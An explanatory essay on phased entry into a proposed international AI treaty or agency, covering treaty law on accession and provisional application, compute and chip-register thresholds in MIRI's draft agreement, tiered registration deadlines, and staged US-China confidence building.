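# Phased entry into an international AI agency: observer status, transition periods and compliance deadlines

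## What it means to join before complying

Under phased entry, a state joins a treaty or an international agency before it meets all the rules, and follows a schedule for meeting the rest. Anyone who proposes an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI), or a treaty limiting frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), has to decide whether to allow phased entry, because the states whose membership matters most also have to change the most to comply.

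Suppose a state wants to join a treaty that forbids training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) above a certain size and requires every owner of a large stock of AI chips to register it. On the day the government decides to join, a company in its territory is two months into a run above the limit, and half of the country's AI chips are unregistered. The government is willing to stop the run and find the chips, but it can't do either immediately. The members could refuse to admit the state until it complies, but the run would then continue outside the treaty. They could admit it at once and treat it as a violator from its first day. Or they could admit it, fully or in part, and set deadlines for ending the run and registering the chips.

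Arms control negotiators have faced this choice before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites and materials to check that states do not divert them to weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from making, holding or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections under the convention.

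### Why proposals count chips and FLOP

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium. An AI model is a file, which anyone who holds it can copy, so there is little to weigh once it exists. Making a frontier model, however, takes an enormous amount of computing, and most proposals therefore set their limits there. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total FLOP of a training run measures its size:

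total FLOP ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. If a company gets 40% of that speed in practice, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, and 10,000 of them reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Chips differ in speed, so proposals count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, uses this unit to define a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents. This is a very low threshold, equal to about two ordinary servers.

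FLOP describes a run, and outsiders cannot easily see a run. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and large clusters of them draw a lot of power. With a complete list of a state's chips, an inspector can work out the most FLOP the state could have spent in a given period. Without a complete list the calculation fails, which makes the unregistered half in the example a bigger problem than it first looks. Even after the company halts its run, nobody outside the country can tell whether another one is going on elsewhere. (FLOP is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, since better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing.)

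### Signature, ratification, accession, entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on joining treaties. These rules cover treaties that found international organisations, so they would cover the charter of an AI agency. Many are defaults that negotiators can replace. The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but never ratified it, though American officials treat many of its rules as custom that applies anyway.

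A state usually signs a treaty first, but its signature commits it to the whole treaty only if the text says so or the negotiating states otherwise intended it to. Under most large treaties, a signatory consents to be bound later, by ratifying, typically after its parliament has approved. A state that did not sign can consent by accession, which has the same legal effect, but only if the treaty allows accession or all the parties agree to it. The founders of an AI agency could therefore rule out accession or set conditions for it. Consent normally takes effect when the state delivers its ratification or accession document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's papers.

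A treaty's entry into force is separate from a state's consent to be bound by it. Negotiators usually agree that the treaty will enter into force after a set number of ratifications. If they agree on nothing, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented. A state that has consented to a treaty not yet in force is a "contracting State". It becomes a "party" once the treaty is in force for it.

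Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force for a state that joins late on the day the state's consent takes effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise. From then on the state must perform the treaty in good faith. It cannot use its domestic law as an excuse, for instance by arguing that parliament has yet to pass the bill creating a chip register. The default rules include no grace period, so the state in the example is in breach on the day it joins.

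A state cannot give itself extra time to comply without a basis in the treaty's text or the agreement of the other members. It can consent to only part of a treaty if the text permits this or the other contracting states agree. It might also try a reservation, which is a unilateral statement that excludes or changes a provision for the state making it. But the negotiators can forbid reservations, and if the treaty founds an organisation, the organisation's competent organ has to accept the reservation unless the treaty provides otherwise.

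Under Article 28, a treaty does not normally apply to acts that were completed, or situations that had ended, before it entered into force for the state concerned. If the company finishes its training run on Monday and the state joins on Tuesday, the training is not a breach. The finished model still exists on Tuesday, but the treaty covers it only if the text bans possessing such a model as well as training one. If drafters ban only training, they give a government reason to let the run finish before joining.

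### Duties before the treaty is in force

Years can pass between signature and entry into force, and two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deal with this gap. Article 18 obliges a state to refrain from "acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty". This duty applies to a state that has signed subject to ratification, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. It also applies to a state that has consented to be bound but is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed.

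If the government had signed but not ratified, the company's run would arguably violate Article 18. If the treaty exists to keep anyone from building a system above some level, a single finished system defeats that purpose, and later compliance can't undo it. The counterargument is that Article 18 requires much less than compliance. If signatories already had to obey every rule, ratification would add nothing, so a signatory that continues what the treaty will later forbid has not necessarily done anything wrong. I expect a government with an expensive run under way would prefer the second reading, and no inspector would yet be in place to contradict its account of the facts. Drafters could narrow the dispute by listing acts that signatories agree would defeat the treaty's purpose, such as starting a larger run or shipping chips to a country outside the treaty.

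The article is weakest for a state that never signs. A treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, so a government planning to accede later can let the run continue until it submits its accession document. A signatory can also release itself from the duty by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party. The United States did this in 2002, when it notified the UN that it would not join the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed.

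Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force, if the text provides for this or the negotiating states agree on it in some other way. The practice is common enough that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote a *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021). One example in the Commission's papers is Protocol No. 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights. States applied some of its provisions provisionally, on terms that ended the arrangement once the protocol entered into force.

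An AI treaty could provisionally apply a small part of its content, such as a halt to new runs above the limit and a first declaration of chips, while parliaments work through the rest. But unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can easily end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, and Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets no notice period. A government could pause its company's run, watch what its rivals do, and then give notice and resume. Negotiators who rely on provisional application would want the treaty to require a notice period longer than the time a paused run needs to finish.

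### Four things that can arrive at different times

Four separate elements of a transition can each have their own timetable, so negotiators can be strict about one and patient about another.

| What arrives in phases | What the timetable settles | How it might look in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The status of the state | When it gains a seat, a vote and a share of the benefits | Observer at first, full member once the chip register is complete |
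| The prohibition | From when a forbidden act counts as a breach | No new run above the limit from the day of joining |
| The removal of what already exists | By when the state must end or dismantle what it had | The current run stops within weeks; the missing chips are on the register within months |
| The inspection | Which sites inspectors may visit, and from when | Two declared data centres in the first month, other sites later |

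An observer may attend meetings and receive information but has no vote and few or no duties. A provisional member has limited rights until it meets stated conditions. A transition period postpones a particular duty for a state that the treaty already binds. A grace period is time to wind down an existing project or stock that the rules forbid. Negotiators can divide a long grace period with interim milestones, which are partial targets with their own dates. Staged monitoring starts with a few sites or simple checks and widens on a schedule. An extension is a formal decision to move any of these deadlines, for one state or for all.

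The prohibition and the removal are the easiest of the four to confuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to make or use the weapons from their first day, but its original timetable allowed ten years for destroying old stocks. That works tolerably well for chemical weapons because a stored shell does not become more dangerous while it awaits destruction, whereas a training run becomes more dangerous as it continues. The run is both an existing project that the state needs time to wind down and a forbidden act that the company repeats every day it keeps the chips running. Unless the treaty requires the company to pause the run, it can use the time granted for removal to finish the model. The registration of chips looks more like the chemical case, since an idle chip adds nothing to anyone's abilities, although only an inspection can confirm that it is idle.

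The order in which the prohibition and inspections begin also matters. If the prohibition starts at once and inspections start a year later, members cannot check one another's promises during that year. If inspections come first, inspectors can count chips before any limit applies, which gives members a baseline for judging later claims. Early status creates another problem, because a state with a vote but an unfinished register can help decide whether its own deadline moves. The underlying fear is that a state could use the waiting time for breakout, a rush to a forbidden capability before other states can stop it.

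### Where things stand in December 2026

No international agency can yet send inspectors into a country to check its AI development. The United Nations has two bodies for AI, but neither carries out inspections. UN secretary-general António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He listed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" among the things states still have to agree on. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, has no inspectors either.

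In September 2026 a group of leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They want companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. The wording is cautious and leaves membership, inspection rights and deadlines open.

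The version of 21 September carried names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries when the Dutch government released the text a day later. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them that day, though the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The missing names matter for phased entry because most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so the states most likely to have a forbidden run under way had not yet asked for the institution that would forbid it.

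On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A report by the UN's news service, carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), quoted him asking states to "begin discussions" on it. The year therefore has to cover the whole negotiation, starting with the first meeting. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to press for it.

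At the same summit the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in a video message that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. If an AI treaty ever worked that way, status under it would be worth money, and states would want that status well before they had finished complying.

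For many governments, though, the obstacle would be a lack of resources. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) described the framework Guterres wants as "globally inclusive", so it would cover states that have no prohibited training run to stop and no office able to keep a chip register. allAfrica reported that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. Guterres called countries' ability to manage AI risks "deeply unequal". He wants the framework to include support for implementing the rules, and has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to pay for some of that support.

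## The case for limits that bind at once, with months to come into order

An agreement can forbid dangerous training from the first day and give a willing but unready state a few months to bring its chips into compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) takes this approach in a draft treaty of fifteen articles, which MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. The team thinks that could take decades.

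The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act only when all members agree. An expert staff, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), would keep the chip register, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write later.

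### Why the training limits come first

Scher and colleagues believe that AI developers are not on track to learn how to control a superintelligence before they build one, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Readers who put the danger much lower will see little reason for the draft, but the argument about timing rests on narrower claims.

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a government that lets a training run finish because the last model turned out harmless is guessing. Policing also gets harder once a dangerous model exists, because inspectors then have to watch what people do with it as well as look for large training runs, and that takes more intrusive inspection.

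Delay also makes the chips harder to count. They spread to more owners, and governments that come to see AI as strategic may start building secret data centres. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, inspectors who could safely ignore clusters below 1,000 chips this year would have to find clusters of about 330 next year and 110 the year after.

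These are good reasons to stop large training runs on a fixed, early day. They are weaker reasons to demand a complete chip register the same day, because a government can order a company to stop within hours, but finding every chip takes longer.

### What applies from the first day

Article IV of the draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Neither ban has a phase-in. The limit on training runs is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected danger, to leave room for better algorithms.

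A government that discovers a run above the limits has to halt it and report it to the CTB, and only the CTB can let it resume. In the example from the previous section, the company would therefore stop its two-month-old run on the day the state joined. The company would gain very little by arguing that its half-trained model already existed and should count as an old one, because the draft treats any further training of an older model as post-training. With 10,000 H100s, at the speed assumed earlier, it would use up the 10^23 FLOP allowance in about seven hours.

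Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP remain legal, but inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve each one in writing. The text has no interim rule for the weeks before the inspectors arrive, so on a strict reading all training above 10^22 FLOP stops at first. That threshold is a hundredth of the headline limit, and 16 H100s can reach it in about a week. The CTB can exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but only once it is operating.

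Under Article VI, a factory must stop making AI chips if the CTB cannot track its output or has not yet begun to, and it can resume only when the CTB declares the tracking acceptable. Unless monitors had moved in beforehand, this would halt nearly all AI chip production in the member states on the first day. The halt might be short because the industry is very concentrated. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and they think only two or three plants can run the process used for most AI chips.

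Article VII applies the same principle to chips in use. If inspectors cannot establish what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off, and the inspectors check that it stays off. How often this would happen depends on how good monitoring technology is.

Under an ordinary grace period, the restricted activity continues while inspectors get ready, so a state gains by moving slowly. If the limits bind at once, the factory or data centre stands idle during that time and its owner loses money every day, which is a strong incentive to prepare early. These losses also make joining more expensive, so a government with a large chip industry might put off ratification.

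The draft has no special status for a state that is trying to comply but running late. It defines unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Once another member raises a concern, the government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Executive Council can then require extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb the data centre. A late state would be treated patiently only if the council chose a mild response.

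### What gets 120 days

Each state has 120 days after entry into force to locate all its existing covered chip clusters, register them and consolidate them in facilities it has declared to the CTB. The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents covers any set of chips worth more than about $500,000 at 2025 prices. The register lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected, and the state must update it at least every 90 days.

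Governments would not have to take ownership of anything. Large data centres can stay where they are and admit inspectors. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a bigger site, but could still use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate the large data centres in days or weeks. Moving the chips takes longer, partly because someone may have to build space for them.

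To find the smaller clusters, governments can require owners to report them, check sales records, interview technicians and pay people to hand chips over. Even a willing government would probably miss some. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in the country are.

Some safeguards apply during the 120 days. A state may not hide clusters or split them up to get below the threshold. It must give 14 days' notice of any transfer of chips and wait for the CTB's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until the CTB has certified its destruction, which stops owners from writing chips off and keeping them.

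Inspection is the weak point. Members can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve the visit by consensus, so while the United States and China are its only members, each can veto an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well, which helps much less with small sites than with large ones.

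Some critics will find even this timetable too slow, since a state that keeps its chips also keeps the means for a quick breakout. Scher and colleagues concede that a new attempt might take a decade or more if states dismantled the chips and the factories. Their proposal lets states keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

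### Models that already exist

The draft does not recall models trained before it enters into force, whatever their size. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had openly released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them, so no government could collect all the copies. But governments can prevent large modifications, because those take a lot of computing. This is why the draft has a separate, lower limit for post-training.

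The exemption also rests on a judgement about how dangerous the old models are. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They also wrote that a model able to automate a substantial part of AI development would require controls on use as well as on training. Models have become far more capable since then, so negotiators at the end of 2026 could not simply carry the exemption over. In a conference version published under the same title in July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still described the plan as technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that further advances could weaken it.

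Exempting old models also rewards a company that rushes to finish a training run before entry into force, as any ban that covers only training does. The draft has no earlier cut-off, but drafters could add one, such as a rule that models finished after signature count as new.

### Tiers instead of a single deadline

A single deadline oddly gives a site with 100,000 chips the same 120 days as a laboratory with 20. In their notes to Article V, Scher and colleagues discuss a tiered variant in which states would declare and centralise all data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that.

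The advantage is that the deadlines could keep pace with what inspectors can check. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The deadlines for small clusters could come later, while the services improve their methods. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

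They object that staging may give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. If a government knows that its 5,000-chip sites will not be counted for months, it has time to move equipment out first. The worry is greatest for small clusters, which would get the most time and are the easiest to conceal. The test ban also gives the sceptics some support. It left out underground tests in 1963, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to cap them at 150 kilotons.

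How much weight the objection deserves depends on the date of the last tier, which the notes leave open. If every tier fell within the original 120 days, the large sites would lose time and the small ones would gain none, so hiding chips would become harder. The objection has real force only if the last tier comes later than that. In an appendix on finding chips, Scher and colleagues set out a schedule in which it comes much later:

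| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Days needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP | Date of registration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

The middle column assumes that the chips run at half their top speed in a fast, low-precision number format, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the previous section's example. Except at the very largest sites, a cluster has to register at about the time it could finish a forbidden run begun on day one, or shortly before. Small clusters can register later because they would take longer to finish such a run. The schedule works less well for post-training old models, because the limit is ten times lower. A cluster of 100 chips could pass that limit in about 12 days but would not have to register until day 100.

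The schedule also conflicts with Article V, which requires the state to have found and consolidated all covered clusters by day 120. If a university still had 50 unregistered H100s on day 121, its government would be in breach of the treaty text but on time under the appendix. The two are partly reconcilable, because owners should have reported all covered clusters to their own authorities by day 100, and the rest of the two years is for tracking down the smallest ones. Negotiators would still have to choose between the two deadlines. The added security risk of the longer schedule may be modest, because a few large facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips.

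### The treaty draft published with the book

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its website carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same FLOP limits, 120 days for chips, 90-day updates and discussion of tiers. The main difference is who governs. An International Superintelligence Agency would be open to all states, and a majority of its 15-member council could order a challenge inspection, so no single country could block a visit to its own data centres during the 120 days.

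The book's draft is more lenient towards runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers' governments report these runs in advance, and a run is approved by default if the agency does not reply within 30 days. The agency can extend this deadline any number of times by sending a notice. The rule would be a sensible protection against bureaucratic delay in a well-staffed agency, but in the first months the agency would still be hiring, and runs could go ahead because nobody had read the reports. Under the MIRI draft, the same shortage of staff would keep the runs from starting. According to the annotations, the IAEA was more than a decade old when the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new duties, whereas an AI treaty has to create its agency from nothing.

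A footnote advises states against first taking smaller steps, such as measures that only preserve the option of a shutdown, on the grounds that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not get much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues are more open to a gradual route to a treaty and sketch a hypothetical path of six stages. In its May 2026 *Summary* of their report, MIRI likewise does not expect countries to reach the full agreement "from a standing start".

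The footnote is hard to reconcile with the timetable it accompanies. In the appendix by Scher and colleagues, governments monitor every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents, prepare buildings to receive chips, and train staff before the agreement enters into force. A state that refused all preliminary steps would have to do this work within the 120 days. The footnote is more persuasive as a warning against replacing a halt with smaller agreements than as one against preparing for a halt.

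### The compute cap of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents an earlier draft treaty, by Miotti and Akash Wasil, that sets immediate limits and has no timetable for compliance. States would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would stay legal under national safety rules.

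Because the ban covers possession and use, it applies to models that companies finished before the treaty. This would remove the reward for finishing a training run early, but the text includes no period for owners to withdraw or delete their models. Applied in mid-2025, the ban would have outlawed all 50 to 100 models that the MIRI draft spares, including those with copies on private computers around the world. Every member would have been in breach from the start, with no realistic way to comply.

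States would also report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities". The treaty sets no deadline for these reports and creates no authority to receive them. Members only promise to negotiate in good faith about founding an agency. The treaty is mainly of historical interest as a design for phased entry, but Miotti did include rules for joining, which both later drafts lack.

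### When a state joins late

Miotti's treaty is open for accession. It enters into force 60 days after the second ratification, and for each later state 30 days after that state delivers its document to join. Both periods run before the state is bound, so they are not transition periods. A government could use the 30 days to stop a training run and switch off a model before the whole treaty applies at once on the thirtieth day.

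The MIRI draft and the If Anyone Builds It draft have no articles on accession or entry into force, so the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. Any state joining late would need the agreement of all the parties. One hesitant negotiating state could also delay entry into force. That matters little for a pact between the United States and China, but much more for a treaty open to the whole world whose limits the drafters consider urgent. In the annotations to the book's draft, the drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law.

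The gap also leaves the 120 days unclear. Both drafts count them from the day the treaty enters into force, without adding "for the state concerned". That could mean a single date for every country, in which case a country that accedes in the third year has missed its deadline before it joins, or a separate date for each country, which gives the newcomer its four months. A few extra words would settle the question for most members, since MIRI presents the agreement as one that other nations join after the United States and China.

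On either reading, the training ban would bind a newcomer from the day it joined. A government could still delay joining until a company had finished a training run, so both drafts put pressure on countries outside the treaty. By default, members would not sell them AI chips, and members could take the same measures against a forbidden run outside the treaty as against one inside it, up to the use of force.

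## The case for building up commitments by stages

Pressure on countries that stay out of the agreement works only once the United States and China have joined, and neither government has agreed to limit training runs. Advocates of a staged approach would start with duties that both could meet now, such as telling each other where their largest data centres are, and add limits later.

Advocates of a staged approach begin their argument with the lack of trust between the United States and China. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that no one should expect a treaty from the US-China dialogue on AI planned for September 2026. The think tank wanted officials to start by sharing their worries about "loss of control", the risk that people could no longer restrain the most advanced models.

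### How much trust a limit needs

Mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China, according to *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), an article on the law and policy site Just Security. Even if that is right, each government still has to believe that the other will hold back too. A simple model, not taken from the article, shows how confident each must be.

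Let p be the probability, in one government's eyes, that its rival will keep a commitment. If the rival keeps it, the government is better off by G for keeping it too than for breaking it. If the rival cheats, the government is worse off by L for having kept its word. Keeping the commitment is then the better choice when

p > L / (G + L)

A government that agreed to halt training could lose a lot if its rival cheated, because the rival might build a decisive lead in secret. If that loss would be three times the gain from a halt that both sides kept, the government has to be more than 75% confident that the rival will comply. Exchanging data centre locations risks less, since satellites can find the largest sites anyway. If the possible loss is a quarter of the gain, the government only has to be more than 20% confident. A government that is 40% confident would therefore refuse the halt and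 accept the exchange. If the exchange went well, its confidence might rise enough for it to accept a bigger step.

Inspections help in a different way, by lowering L, because a government that catches cheating early loses less from it. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

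The argument for stages fails if a government thinks it would do better by racing even while its rival holds back. G is then negative, and the government won't hold back however much it trusts its rival. Small steps can build confidence between governments that both want restraint, but they can't make a government want it. A government that prefers to race might still willingly exchange information and use what it learned to plan its own race.

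It is also hard to tell from an easy first step whether a government would take a difficult one. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, but neither country's policy depended on the other's. Each thought the restraint was a good idea anyway. In the model's terms, L was close to zero, so we can infer little from the declaration about how either government would respond to a limit that harmed its interests.

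### What early disclosure makes possible

Another reason for governments to begin with small duties is that politics moves slowly. Rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten likewise expect that people may respond only once they see concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents from the start to give governments and the public evidence of harm.

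If a crisis creates the will for a treaty, governments will have little time to prepare one. Scher and colleagues list work states could begin today, including sharing the locations of large data centres, setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and paying for trial inspections that use satellite data. They also advise against building covert data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. Companies that expect an agreement could install the monitoring equipment in advance, so inspectors would only have to check it.

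Regular disclosures are worth more than a single one because the figures have to add up from year to year:

this year's chips = last year's chips + deliveries − exports and destroyed chips

Suppose a government declares 400,000 H100-equivalents. Over the next year, manufacturers record sales of 150,000 more delivered to the country, and the government documents that 20,000 were exported or destroyed. It should then declare 530,000. If it declares 480,000, the other states know to ask about the missing 50,000, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours at the speed assumed in the first section.

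This method cannot verify the first declaration, because there is no earlier one to check it against. A government that leaves out 100,000 chips at the start can keep leaving them out, and its later figures will still be consistent. Finding those chips would require old sales records and intelligence. Starting early still helps, because every chip delivered after the first declaration is counted, and the older, uncounted chips become a smaller share of the total as the stock grows.

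### Six stages from a declaration to a full agreement

In Appendix C of their report, Scher and colleagues describe six stages, none with a date, through which talks between the United States and China could grow into the draft treaty. They call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

| Stage | What states do | What has to happen before the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Foundations | The two heads of state rule out certain uses of AI, and their governments start tracking chips | No stated condition |
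| 2. Transparency | The two governments make confidential disclosures every year and give notice of large training runs | They decide to negotiate limits |
| 3. Commitments | They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying chip use | They reach agreement |
| 4. Full agreement | The measures in the draft treaty take effect | No stated condition |
| 5. Research on safety | Countries work on how to build superintelligence safely | Researchers and governments find solutions |
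| 6. Safe superintelligence | Countries put the solutions into practice | (last stage) |

The opening declaration would include a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Scher and colleagues say this would build on a 2024 US-China agreement about AI and nuclear weapons. If Brookings is right about how that agreement came about, it is a weak foundation, because neither side gave anything up in exchange.

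In the more demanding Stage 2, the two governments would tell each other every year what their most consequential AI systems are for and what they can do, what hardware runs them, and where the data centres are and how large. The disclosures would leave out model weights and algorithms, which protects the companies' most valuable secrets. Each government would also announce in advance any training runs and deployments above an agreed size. Other countries could start disclosing voluntarily, using the same forms.

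In the third stage, the two governments would negotiate the training ban and the rules on chips and research, and test methods for checking what chips are doing. They would find problems with those methods before anyone's security depended on them. This is an advantage over a treaty that relies on untested inspectors from its first day.

However, no limit on training takes effect before stage 4, so until then a company could legally train a model of any size as long as its government gave notice. The 120 days for registering chips would also start only at stage 4. Scher and colleagues argue that chips become harder to count the longer governments wait, which is a reason to start earlier. Tracking chips from stage 1 would reduce this problem, but companies would go on training larger models in the meantime.

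By the last two stages, the limits are in place, and the remaining work is research into controlling superintelligence, preventing misuse and avoiding an extreme concentration of power. A deadline for stage 5 would undermine the halt, because development could resume before anyone had solved these problems.

The stages also describe how the whole agreement grows, and they include no separate path for countries that join late. A state that joined during stage 2 could begin by filling in disclosure forms, but one that joined during stage 4 would have to comply with the entire treaty at once and would face the difficulties described in the previous section.

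### Joining a general treaty before its protocols

A framework convention is easier for latecomers to join. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) defines it as a treaty that sets broad duties first and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. It usually contains shared objectives, some general commitments, and rules creating a secretariat and a conference of the parties, where members meet to negotiate the protocols. The general commitments are legally binding once the convention enters into force, but they may require a state only to take "measures" or to "develop policies and strategies".

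The state in the running example could therefore join on the first day without breaking any rule, even if its company was still training the forbidden model. It could then take part in the talks on a protocol to limit training runs. Usually only members of the convention can join a protocol, but they do not have to join any. Governments like this arrangement partly because it guarantees them a place in later negotiations, which makes it harder for rivals to settle an issue without them.

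Each protocol must be negotiated and ratified separately, which can be quick or take many years. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in 1985 and its Montreal Protocol only two years later. They adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until 2005. The United States ratified the climate convention but never ratified Kyoto. Similarly, the most important state could easily join a general AI convention without accepting the limits in its protocols.

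Villalobos and Maas warn that an AI convention could be ineffective, "like many framework conventions before it". They recommend a hybrid, a first treaty with a wide scope that already contains firm duties where states agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by setting detailed rules on transporting waste and leaving the disputed question of liability to a later protocol. In an AI treaty, the firm duties might cover pre-release testing and incident reports, which the leaders who signed the call for control of frontier models in September already support.

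As Scholefield and colleagues report, Villalobos and Maas also want the convention to list possible protocols from the outset, with timelines for negotiating them. This is better than leaving the next step open, but governments can hold the negotiations on time without reaching an agreement.

The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, which it opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that did not help negotiate it need the unanimous consent of its members to join. Its value will depend on whether ratifications extend beyond Europe, according to ENSURED's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. The convention would also be a poor basis for a protocol on training runs, because it makes exceptions for national security, defence and activities before deployment. Villalobos and Maas have a separate, worldwide treaty in mind.

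At the UN, governments could start with something less formal than a convention. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a roadmap with annexes on particular subjects. The first is a common framework for testing frontier models, which regulators and the UN's scientific panel would help develop. The framework would include disclosure thresholds and baseline transparency requirements, much like the duties in stage 2 of Appendix C, but would cover many more countries.

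### A timetable in years

Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, gives a timetable. The organisation would enforce a moratorium on unauthorised development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. It would also coordinate an international research programme and oversee how countries use and share the results. Christoph divides the work into three phases over five to seven years:

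- Years 1-2: the legal framework and the founding of the institution
- Years 2-4: building up its capacity to operate, and pilot programmes
- Years 4-7: full operation, with continuing adjustments

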